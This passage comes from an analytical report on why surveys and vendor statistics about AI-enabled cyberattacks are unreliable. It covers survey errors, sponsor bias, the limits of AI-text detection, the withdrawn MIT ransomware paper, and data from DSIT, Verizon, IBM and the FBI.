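Memory errors also inflate the results. Respondents who had an attack 15 months ago may report it when asked about the past year, an error survey researchers call telescoping. Reep-van den Bergh and Junger recommend asking first about a longer period and then about the past year, so that respondents can report older attacks in answer to the first question.

### Errors that don't cancel

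Florêncio and Herley are best known for a different criticism, of surveys that estimate how much money cybercrime costs. Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, because a loss can't be less than zero, but can overstate it by any amount. Wrong answers therefore don't cancel out, and the average tends to be too high.

Extrapolation greatly magnifies errors in individual answers. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so a single claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, two answers out of roughly 5,000 would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion if the commission hadn't discarded them. One of them was a claim for $999,999 of stolen intellectual property, which isn't identity theft.

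A careful survey can have the same problem even if every answer is true, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. In a sample of 1,000 people of whom 2% are victims, only 20 have losses to report, and one of them might account for half the total. Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle, and advise readers to discard loss estimates published without a median or some other measure of concentration. In Gartner's 2007 survey the mean was $857 and the median $200, a sign that a few large claims dominated the result.

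Most of this doesn't apply to a question like "Has your organisation faced an AI-enabled attack?" In a survey of 1,000 people, each false yes adds only 0.1 percentage points to the result. Florêncio and Herley make the same distinction in slides for the same paper, contrasting loss surveys with election polls, in which each person has one vote, there are no outliers and errors cancel.

Errors in yes/no answers cancel only if false yeses and false noes are about equally common, which they aren't for rare events. If 1% of people are victims and 1% of everyone else invents an attack, about half of the people who report an attack made it up, however large the survey is. This part of the criticism also applies to surveys about AI, as does the part about non-response. But habitual liars can't explain the high figures in the previous section. If 1% of respondents lie, they add at most one percentage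 point to a result of 45% or 59%. Honest mistakes about whether an attacker used AI could add more, because they aren't limited to a small share of respondents.

The criticism applies fully when a survey asks what AI-enabled attacks cost. Assessors would most like an answer to this question, because risk assessments often measure harm in dollars, but it is the one surveys are worst at answering.

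Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the findings of cybercrime surveys. Their colleague Adam Shostack, who had co-written a book equally critical of security surveys, defended some of them. In *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, he separates surveys of things people know, such as their budget or number of staff, from surveys of what people think, and says both can be useful. Replying to a reader, he gave voting intentions and consumer confidence as examples of the second type, and noted that consumer confidence has been a good predictor of spending.

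Shostack weakened this modest defence himself by adding that the average security headcount of several unrelated large companies is of little use to anyone. But the distinction between what respondents know and what they think is useful for surveys about AI. Answers about whether an attacker used AI are often only beliefs, even though they look like knowledge. Consumer confidence is useful because researchers have compared it with later spending. A survey of beliefs about attackers would need a similar track record before anyone could use it as a predictor.

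### Do security companies' surveys overstate attacks?

The best way to check a survey is to compare it with other data. Woods and Walter (2022), in *Reviewing Estimates of Cybercrime Victimisation and Cyber Risk Likelihood*, reviewed 48 studies and found that estimates of the share of organisations that suffer an attack ranged from 0.21% to 66%. Much of the contrast is between surveys by the security companies Sophos and CrowdStrike and claims data from Coalition, a cyber insurer.

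| Evidence | What it counts | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos and CrowdStrike surveys | Organisations that reported a ransomware attack | 37–66% |
| Coalition's insurance claims | Policyholders that claimed for any kind of incident | About 3–5% |
| Woods and Walter's own count | Incidents that became public | 0.0005% |

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is only one kind of incident, so it should be less common than all incidents combined. Yet the surveys' figures for ransomware are 7 to 22 times the insurer's figure for all incidents. Woods and Walter infer that security companies' surveys overstate the problem.

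The two sources count different things, which weakens the inference. A company can truthfully report in a survey a ransomware attack that its software blocked within seconds, but it has no reason to make an insurance claim for it. Claims also leave out losses below the deductible and losses the policy doesn't cover. Insurers can turn away badly defended customers, and the insured companies may be smaller than those in the surveys. Coalition also has an interest in the result, because it sells itself on preventing attacks and benefits when its customers seem to have few of them.

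These differences could explain much of the gap between the two figures. If the 37% figure were right for Coalition's customers and 4% of them made a claim, at least 89% of ransomware victims never claimed. That is believable if most of the attacks did no damage, but not if they locked up the company's systems, since companies buy the insurance to cover exactly that. So the surveys either include many attacks that did little damage or overstate the number of attacks, and quite possibly both.

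Non-response alone probably can't explain the gap. By the odds formula above, victims would have to be 14 times as likely to answer as other companies to turn a true rate of 4% into 37%, and 47 times as likely to turn it into 66%. A bias that large seems implausible, so much of the difference probably comes from the definition of an attack, the choice of companies and mistaken reports.

The review also contains evidence against blaming sponsors for the high figures. Government and academic surveys, whose sponsors had nothing to sell, also produced high figures when they counted phishing emails received. Almost every organisation receives phishing emails, so a survey that counts them as attacks will find attacks very common, whoever pays for it. Random sampling doesn't remove this sensitivity to wording. The nine European surveys that Reep-van den Bergh and Junger reviewed all used large random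 samples of the public, but their estimates of the share of people who had suffered from malware in a year ranged from 2% to 15%. Reep-van den Bergh and Junger couldn't tell how much of that range came from differences in method and how much from real differences between countries or years.

Avoiding surveys doesn't guarantee a better answer. Woods and Walter's count of public incidents implies that one organisation in 200,000 has an incident, which is absurdly low. Coalition's figure is 6,000 to 10,000 times higher, because most victims never make their incidents public. If the insurance claims are anywhere near accurate, counting public incidents underestimates the rate by far more than the surveys overestimate it.

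Woods and Walter's review is therefore evidence that the ransomware surveys greatly overstate how often organisations suffer the kind of attack that leads to an insurance claim, not that vendor surveys overstate in general. Its comparisons can't show whether the sponsors' interests caused the overstatement. SANS's 78% figure for AI-enabled attacks calls for the same caution.

### What sponsors and respondents have to gain

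There are good reasons to suspect sponsors anyway. In *FUD* (short for fear, uncertainty and doubt), Florêncio, Herley and Shostack (2014) tried to explain why dubious numbers are so common in computer security. They borrowed an idea from the drug policy researcher Peter Reuter, who argued that "mythical numbers" spread when one group wants a number to be high and no group wants it to be low or accurate. Many more people in security gain from exaggerating threats than from understating them. Insurers like Coalition are a partial exception, and AI developers may be too, since they have mixed motives when they describe the misuse of their own models.

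A sponsor can get the result it wants without falsifying anything. It can ask whether AI is making attacks worse without asking whether ordinary defences still stop them. It can define an attack broadly. After the answers come in, it can put the most alarming one in the press release and leave others out, or decide not to publish the survey. Outsiders see only what the sponsor releases, and they rarely know how many questions it asked or how many surveys it ran. Corrections tend to come late, if at all. For example, a paper on AI-driven ransomware by MIT researchers and the company Safe Security had already spread widely when MIT withdrew it.

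Respondents have interests too. A security chief who wants a larger budget has a reason to describe the threat as new and growing, and blaming a breach on attackers' use of AI is less embarrassing than admitting that someone forgot to install an update. But an anonymous survey answer does little for the respondent's budget, so deliberate exaggeration is probably not the main problem. It seems more likely that people whose job includes asking for money to counter threats come to believe what they tell their boards. Other respondents would rather not admit to an attack, even anonymously.

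Nobody has measured the effect of sponsorship on security surveys the way medical researchers have for drug trials. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, for example, about 64% of the sponsored studies would.

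The standard checks for bias didn't explain this. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Similarly, the press release for Bitdefender's 2026 survey presented respondents' opinion that attackers had used AI as "confirmed" experience.

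*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. This addresses the objection that drug companies may just pay for trials of better drugs. The antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

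Most of this effect arose because companies left some trials unpublished, and it shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. It was also smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing one. Security surveys have no such requirement. A sponsor that wanted to be believed could publish its questionnaire before running the survey and all the results afterwards.

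These numbers from drug trials can't be applied directly to surveys, because a drug trial compares two treatments and an opinion survey usually makes no comparison. Dividing a security company's percentage by 1.27 would therefore not correct it. The bias in surveys could well be larger, since drug trials have standard outcomes and regulators who inspect the data.

The medical debate also produced the best defence of sponsored research. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), the statistician Jonathan Sterne opposes a proposal to mark down every trial with industry funding. He argues that companies often run trials well, and that the problems are mostly unreported results and the choice of what to compare a drug with. Funding is therefore a reason to search harder for missing evidence and examine the comparison closely, but "not in itself a reason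 to dismiss" the evidence.

His main example is the painkiller Vioxx. A trial supported by its maker, Merck, found about five times as many heart attacks among patients who took Vioxx as among those who took an older drug, naproxen. The published paper suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its risk to the heart, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. The trial's results were an early warning of that risk, which a reader could have missed either by dismissing the trial because Merck paid for it or by trusting the paper's interpretation.

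The results in the previous section suggest that the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents explain more of the disagreement between surveys than who paid for them. The figures don't closely follow the sponsors' interests. The publisher O'Reilly has much less to gain from fear of attackers than Bitdefender, but their figures on AI-generated phishing and similar attacks were close, at 55% and 59.2%. The lowest figure for experience of attacks, one in four, came from Team8, which invests in security start-ups, and the highest, 78%, came from a training institute. Bitdefender also chose to publish the finding that 17.5% of respondents called AI-enabled attacks mostly media hype. However, all of these organisations profit in some way from concern about security, so the comparison can't rule out a bias they share.

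## Whether defenders can tell that an attacker used AI

Even a genuine, honest survey respondent who is well informed about their own network may not know whether an attacker used AI. Most AI use happens on the attacker's own computer, before anything reaches the victim. An attacker might ask a chatbot to translate an email, explain how a piece of software works or repair a script. The victim sees only the finished email or script, and a person could have written something very similar.

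### What a defender sees

Security staff who suspect that an attacker used AI mostly have to rely on the wording of an email, the style of the code, the network traffic or the speed of the attack. All of these clues can also be explained without AI.

| What the defender sees | Why it might suggest AI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent email with no typos | Chatbots write fluently | A fluent criminal, or text copied from a real company email |
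| Tidy code with a comment on every step | AI models often write code this way | A careful programmer, or code copied from a tutorial |
| Traffic to an AI company's servers | Malware may be consulting a model | Employees using chatbots at work |
| Hundreds of actions in a few minutes | AI works faster than people | An ordinary script or a rented hacking kit |

An attack's speed is particularly weak evidence that the attacker used AI. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026), from a company that sells phishing training and email security, describes a criminal group that sent 8,037 emails in one day. The group used a rented phishing kit, which KnowBe4 credits with keeping hundreds of campaigns consistent "without manual intervention". The kit is enough to explain the pace, whether or not the group also used AI.

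KnowBe4 also points out that email leaves analysts few of the concrete traces that malware does. The company is discussing how to identify attackers, but anyone trying to tell which tools an attacker used has the same limited evidence.

Analysts sometimes judge that an attacker used AI from the style of the code. Sublime Security, an email security company, cites a phishing campaign against US organisations in August 2025 in which Microsoft's analysts concluded that an AI model had generated code. They may well have been right, but a team without Microsoft's resources is more likely to only suspect AI use, as Bromiley's did.

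A lack of clues is also weak evidence that the attacker didn't use AI. An attacker who uses a chatbot in a browser at home creates no traffic on the victim's network, and can edit the chatbot's text until nothing about it stands out.

### What can prove AI use

The best proof is a record of what the attacker asked a model to do. Some malware contains the text of a prompt or sends requests to a model while it runs. Police who seize a suspect's computer may find saved chats. AI developers can check the records of accounts on their own services.

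These records cover only some cases. Malware that a chatbot wrote may not contain a prompt. Police seize few attackers' computers, and an AI developer can't see what people do with a rival's model or with one they run themselves. An ordinary company that has just been attacked usually has none of these records.

Even a prompt inside malware doesn't prove that there was an attack. The security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, and one of its researchers believed that criminals were already using it. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, it was a prototype from New York University. ESET replied that its findings remained valid because the samples were still the first known ransomware of their kind. That is a fair point about the software, but the prototype shouldn't be counted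 as an attack.

Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks to security analyses by AI companies, which can look at attackers' accounts. They say the harms from scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity is limited. It is much easier to prove that some attackers use AI than to identify which of a typical company's incidents involved it.

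### How much spam and phishing AI writes

Email offers the best chance of actually measuring attackers' use of AI, because researchers can run AI-text detectors over huge numbers of messages. These programs estimate whether a model wrote a passage, but their estimates are hard to check because the criminals who sent the emails won't disclose how they wrote them.

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any of those that a detector flagged counted as a false positive. The researchers also generated emails with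 AI to see how many the detectors caught.

Researchers tried three detectors and used the most precise one for their estimates. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam they studied and at least 14% of the business email compromise, in which an attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. If a detector flags, say, 2% of emails from before AI writing tools were widely used and 51% of recent ones, false positives can't explain much of the increase unless human spammers have greatly changed how they write.

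Sensitivity is harder to check because, although the researchers could measure how often a detector caught their own AI-written emails, attackers may use other models and edit the results. The figures are minimums, since any missed emails would put the true share above the estimate. They also measure the share of emails rather than attackers, so a few prolific spammers who adopt AI can raise them a lot.

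Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) also gives some idea of what attackers gain. It found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Attackers also seemed to be testing reworded versions of the same message. Hao, quoted in Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025), says better writing makes spam harder to detect and "potentially more convincing". Counting AI-written emails can't show whether more people fell for them.

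KnowBe4 and its competitor Hoxhunt have published their own estimates. Hoxhunt's appear in Cartier's *AI Phishing Attacks* and the company's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026). KnowBe4's appear in Security Magazine's *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI* and TechIntelPro's *KnowBe4 Research Finds 86% of Phishing Attacks Are AI-Driven* (2026).

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
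| Hao and colleagues | AI-written spam | April 2025 | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | AI-written business email compromise | April 2025 | At least 14% |
| Hoxhunt, by Cartier | Phishing emails written entirely by AI | Early 2025 | 0.7–4.7% |
| Hoxhunt | AI-generated phishing, as a share of threats users reported | December 2025; January 2026 | 56%; 40% |
| KnowBe4, in Security Magazine | Phishing emails with "some use of AI" | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
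| KnowBe4, in TechIntelPro | "AI driven" phishing attacks | Published April 2026 | 86% |

For roughly the same months, KnowBe4's figure is more than 17 times Hoxhunt's highest. The companies see different emails, but their definitions probably explain more of the gap, because "some use of AI" could include a human-written email that a chatbot corrected. Cartier calls emails that AI has merely improved "near impossible to track". If that's right, it's hard to see how KnowBe4 could count them.

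KnowBe4 also reported that 92% of "polymorphic" phishing attacks used AI. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* quotes KnowBe4's definition of these attacks as series of emails that differ only in a small detail. A simple script can make such changes, so they aren't evidence of AI.

Hoxhunt's jump from under 5% to 56% should also be interpreted cautiously, because attackers around the world are unlikely to have all taken up AI in the same month. A few very large campaigns could have caused the jump, or a change in how Hoxhunt identifies AI-written text. The share fell to 40% a month later, which fits large campaigns slightly better than a change in method.

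ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably repeated KnowBe4's figure, the highest of the early ones. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quotes ENISA as reporting AI use in over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025, which matches KnowBe4's figure in size and dates. Elsewhere ENISA applied "more than 80 percent" to all observed social engineering worldwide, a much broader claim because social engineering also includes phone calls and text messages.

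Something similar happened to the Columbia study. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) is an AI-generated summary in the same incident monitor that listed Bitdefender's survey as an incident. It turns the study's 51% for spam into over half of "all spam and malicious emails" and leaves out the 14% for business email compromise.

High accuracy figures for detectors can also mislead. Researchers at Teesside University report 96% accuracy for software that analyses writing style, but they tested it on only 63 emails and used a single AI model, GPT-4. Signs of urgency were among the most useful clues. These may help to separate phishing from legitimate email, but Barracuda found no significant difference in urgency between AI-written and human-written attacks.

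Detection will probably get harder as AI writing becomes more like human writing. Sublime Security cites a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that this similarity limits how well any detector can do. The measure of similarity is the total variation distance, which is 0 if AI and human texts are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector,

sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

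If the distance is 0.2, a detector that catches 60% of AI-written emails must also flag at least 40% of human-written ones. This limit applies when a detector judges one text at a time from its words alone. Researchers who know a detector's error rates can still use it to estimate the AI-written share of a large collection, as Hao and colleagues did.

### What mistakes do to a survey result

Security staff who answer a survey are also acting as detectors of AI use, but nobody has measured their error rates against old emails. If a survey asks whether an organisation has faced an AI-enabled attack, sensitivity is the share answering yes among organisations that have faced one, and the false-positive rate is the share answering yes among those that have not.

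reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The rates in the table below are invented.

| | True share | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct reports | False reports | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacks are rare | 20% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 32% | 44% |
| AI attacks are nearly universal | 90% | 50% | 10% | 45% | 1% | 46% |
| Still rare, but more false alarms | 20% | 60% | 60% | 12% | 48% | 60% |

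The first two results are almost the same, although AI-enabled attacks reach 20% of organisations in one case and 90% in the other. Both results are within one percentage point of the 45% of SANS respondents who reported a confirmed AI-enabled attack, so the SANS figure alone can't rule out either case.

In the last row, the survey result has risen from 44% to 60% only because people blame AI more readily. There were no extra attacks, but a newspaper would still report the rise as a surge.

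A false-positive rate of 60% is possible because organisations have many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a security team examines 100 incidents in a year, none of which involved AI, and has a 0.5% chance of wrongly blaming AI for each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. With an error rate of 0.9%, the chance rises to 60%, so a team that is right about more than 99% of incidents would still probably give the wrong answer to the survey.

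Anyone who knew the two error rates could work backwards to the truth:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the first row of the table, that gives (44 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 20%. If the two rates are equal, attacked and unattacked organisations are equally likely to report an attack, so the formula divides by zero and the survey can't be used to estimate the share that were attacked.

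Survey companies could estimate these rates by showing security staff a mix of incidents from before ChatGPT and staged attacks in which the testers used AI, then asking which ones involved AI. None of the sponsors seems to have tried this.

### Undercounting and overcounting

Team8 says that most AI-driven attacks pass for human activity, which is a good argument that sensitivity is low. Cartier makes much the same point about emails that attackers improve with AI, and the attackers who edit most carefully will be the hardest to catch.

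The opposite argument is that publicity leads people to attribute too many attacks to AI. A security manager who has read that 86% of phishing is "AI driven" will more readily blame AI for a well-written email. This is reasonable, since someone who believes that figure should guess that any given phishing email involved AI. But a survey of people who reason this way only reflects the headline they read, so it isn't independent evidence that the headline is right.

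Both arguments can be right about the kind of error, and the formula shows which error is larger. A survey overstates the true share if false reports outnumber missed cases:

(1 − true share) × false-positive rate > true share × (1 − sensitivity)

If defenders correctly identify 60% of AI-enabled attacks and wrongly attribute 40% of other attacks to AI, the two errors cancel out when half of all attacks use AI. The survey overestimates the share when the true figure is lower than that and underestimates it when the true figure is higher. If defenders identify 50% of AI-enabled attacks and misattribute 10% of the others, the errors cancel out at about 17%. Whether surveys overcount or undercount therefore depends partly on how common AI-enabled attacks are, which is what the surveys are meant to measure.

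Team8's argument probably gets stronger over time. If criminals come to use chatbots as routinely as office workers do, they will use AI somewhere in nearly every attack. Under the broad definition, surveys would then miss far more AI-assisted attacks than they wrongly count. But in many of the missed attacks, a chatbot would only have tidied up a sentence, so surveys could greatly undercount AI use without greatly undercounting harm.

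### The MIT and Safe Security paper

Studies of attack records can go wrong in the same way if researchers are too quick to classify attackers as AI users. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper published in April 2025 by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues at MIT's Sloan business school and the security company Safe Security, became notorious for this. It attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks to groups that use AI, and its subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

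The 80.83% covers all 2,272 attacks by eight groups that the researchers classed as AI users, whether or not each attack used AI.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page headed "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
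| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace blog post about detecting and stopping Cactus |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page by the security company Halcyon about an attack on one business |
| FunkSec | 74 | Report by the security company Check Point on a group "powered by AI" |

The four groups with CISA advisories carried out three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks. The reference list describes those advisories only as overviews. The title of the page on Akira includes a forecast for 2025, so the page is an odd source for a claim about attacks in 2024. The FunkSec source is the only one whose title describes a group that already used AI, and FunkSec carried out 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks.

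Even if all eight groups did use AI, the paper wouldn't show how often. If each had used it in just one attack, the AI-enabled share would be 8 out of 2,811, or 0.3%. The method also makes the 81% figure depend heavily on a few yes-or-no decisions. Reclassifying LockBit alone would cut it to 52%.

The total of 2,811 also appears to cover only ten groups rather than all ransomware. A later table in the paper lists ten "AI-associated" groups, the eight above plus Play and Medusa, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. So the 80.83% appears to be eight groups' share of ten groups' attacks. If all ten are "AI-associated", according to the table's title, the same method should have given 100%.

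Siegel and colleagues also treated ordinary automation as AI. They gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Their examples of AI-powered ransomware included Conti, which searched networks for backups, and LockBit, which often struck at night or at weekends. Software can search for backups without using AI, and criminals don't need AI to know that offices are usually empty at those times.

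The claim spread widely before experts challenged it. MIT Sloan promoted it in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

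Then the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports his objection that the paper claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI. He said he monitored many of these groups and knew this was untrue. He also argued, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that incident responders still find attackers getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

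Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, criticised the method. By his reading, the paper counted a group as using AI if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and never explained how anyone had established that. He added that several of the groups had stopped operating before 2023, one before the release of the first GPT model.

The criticism of the paper's method is decisive, but some of the other objections are weaker. The paper lists defunct names such as Emotet among its examples of AI capabilities, but not in the table behind the 2,811 attacks, so they damage its credibility without changing the 80.83% figure. An attack that starts with a stolen password can still involve AI, because the attacker can use a chatbot afterwards. Beaumont and Hutchins say that groups they tracked did not use AI. They might well have detected AI-powered malware, but like everyone else,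 they could easily miss a gang member who asks a chatbot for help.

Critics also saw a possible conflict of interest. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sit on a Safe Security board and that the company funds the collaboration. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the company. The error is visible in the paper's own tables, and a conflict of interest is not needed to explain it.

In late 2025 MIT Sloan took the paper down, posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and gave the blog post a more neutral title. Siegel promised a revised version, but none seems to have appeared. TechRadar covered the withdrawal without mentioning its earlier article by the same journalist, which, according to Pixel Envy, included the claim that "only 20% of ransomware is not powered by A.I."

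In his reply to the critics, Siegel said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. The second point is right. The first may be true, but the paper doesn't measure AI use over time. The ten groups' attacks rose by only 2% between 2023 and 2024, from 2,751 to 2,811, and a count of attacks doesn't show how many of them used AI.

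## What breach investigations, crime reports and official surveys show

Records of breaches and crimes can help check a survey's suggestion that AI has caused a surge in attacks, even when nobody knows which attackers used AI. If AI has made attackers much more harmful, breaches and losses should go up whether or not the victims know the reason. But a rise could have other causes, and if the totals stay flat, AI may still be helping attackers while better defences cancel out their gains.

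### A survey with a random sample

The UK government commissions one of the most careful regular surveys of attacks on ordinary organisations. The polling company Ipsos conducts it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database and interviewed 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, nearly all by phone. Interviewers asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security.

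In DSIT's survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same as a year earlier and down from 50% the year before that. Most of them had identified phishing, which affected 38% of all businesses. The 43% is a poor guide to damage because DSIT also counts attacks that the victim's defences stopped. Only 19% of the affected businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, reported a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files.

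The share of all businesses that reported ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, and among businesses with any breach or attack it fell from 6% to 3%. Those figures include failed attempts. DSIT's narrower measure of ransomware crime counts only cases with a ransom demand, and it was 1% of all businesses in both years. The survey is therefore good evidence that fewer businesses noticed ransomware attacks, but not that fewer received a ransom demand.

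Attacks may, however, have become more damaging without becoming more widespread. Among affected businesses, the share that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%, and the share that got back to normal within a day fell from 92% to 87%. But the share of large businesses that suffered a cybercrime other than phishing fell from 15% to 6%, although only 155 large businesses took part.

The latest survey added questions about AI, but only about organisations' own use of it. Its evidence about attackers comes from 44 follow-up interviews in October and November 2025. Most of the organisations weren't explicitly aware of AI in any attempted attack, but they assumed that attackers were using it, for example to write phishing emails. This helps to explain the high figures in other surveys. If SANS had asked the interviewees whether they'd had a "confirmed or suspected" AI-enabled attack,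 many could honestly have said yes without seeing any evidence of it.

Interviewees also felt that phishing was increasing, but the survey found no increase among businesses. The share that experienced phishing went from 42% to 38% over two years, and affected businesses faced attacks about as often as before. Affected charities did report more frequent attacks, with the share attacked at least weekly rising from 18% to 26%. DSIT couldn't tell whether the interviewees were facing more phishing or had better software for noticing it.

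At most 43% of UK businesses can have identified an AI-enabled attack, because only 43% identified any attack. SANS's 78% is far above that limit, and above even the 69% of large UK businesses that identified any attack. Much of the gap probably exists because SANS surveys security staff, whom most small firms don't employ. DSIT's technical report makes this criticism of other surveys in general. Organisations with fewer than 50 employees make up about 97% of UK businesses, excluding sole traders, so the 78% doesn't describe the typical UK business.

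The UK survey samples businesses at random, but non-response could still bias its results. Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried took part, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible entries. DSIT suspects that badly hit firms are less willing to answer, though it has no direct evidence. If attacked businesses were half as likely as others to respond, the true share of businesses attacked would be about 60% rather than the reported 43%; if they were twice as likely, it would be about 27%. The official margin of error, at most 2.6 percentage points either way, doesn't account for this bias. The trend is more trustworthy than the level, because Ipsos has used much the same method each year and a constant bias would affect every year similarly.

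The trend in Australia was different. For *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026), the Australian Institute of Criminology surveyed 10,593 people recruited from online panels between May and July 2025. The share who had experienced fraud and scams in the past year rose from 9.7% to 11.1%, and the share hit by the most obvious form of ransomware rose from 2.5% to 3.1%. Cybercrime as a whole fell, and average losses didn't change. The survey sorts crimes into online abuse, malware, identity crime and fraud, not by whether the criminal used AI, so it can't show whether AI contributed to the rise in scams.

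### Breaches that investigators record

The best-known collection of investigated cases is the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, published annually by the US telecoms company Verizon. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the cases come from Verizon's own investigators and from police, forensic firms, insurers and industry groups. Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and calls it a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person.

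The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. The previous edition had 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches. This 80% rise in breaches may not reflect a real surge like the one the surveys reported, because the mix of contributors changes every year and the total can jump when a new one starts sending cases. Breaches also went from 55% of incidents to about 71%, which suggests a change in contributors, since criminals are unlikely to have become that much better at stealing data in a single year.

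Percentages within the data are somewhat safer to compare than totals. According to Security Point Break (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in for the first time. Stolen credentials fell to 13%, partly because Verizon changed its categories. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, links the rise to AI, which it says has sped up attacks "from months to hours".

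That may well be part of the explanation, but the 31% includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. News coverage dropped this distinction within days. The headline of Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) called breaches that began with a software flaw AI-related. Thailand's national computer emergency team went further in ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full title attributes 31% of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks. A reader who saw that number could easily believe that investigators had measured attackers' use of AI and that the result supported the surveys. According to Mengesha and colleagues' summary, Verizon's overall view is that AI mainly automates and scales up techniques that attackers already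 used.

IBM's annual study of the cost of breaches (2026) put AI-enabled breaches at one in four malicious breaches, a 56% increase over the previous year, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches.

The extra $1 million doesn't measure uplift. Attackers may save deepfakes for rich companies, which would have lost more than average anyway. Companies probably also investigate expensive breaches more thoroughly, which makes them more likely to discover that the attacker used AI. IBM says most of these attacks involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware, the uses of AI that victims are most likely to notice. If an attacker only asked a chatbot for advice, the breach would probably be counted in the comparison group.

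### Fraud complaints that mention AI

The FBI's figures come from complaints that victims file online with its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. It labels 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of those losses, from about 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI.

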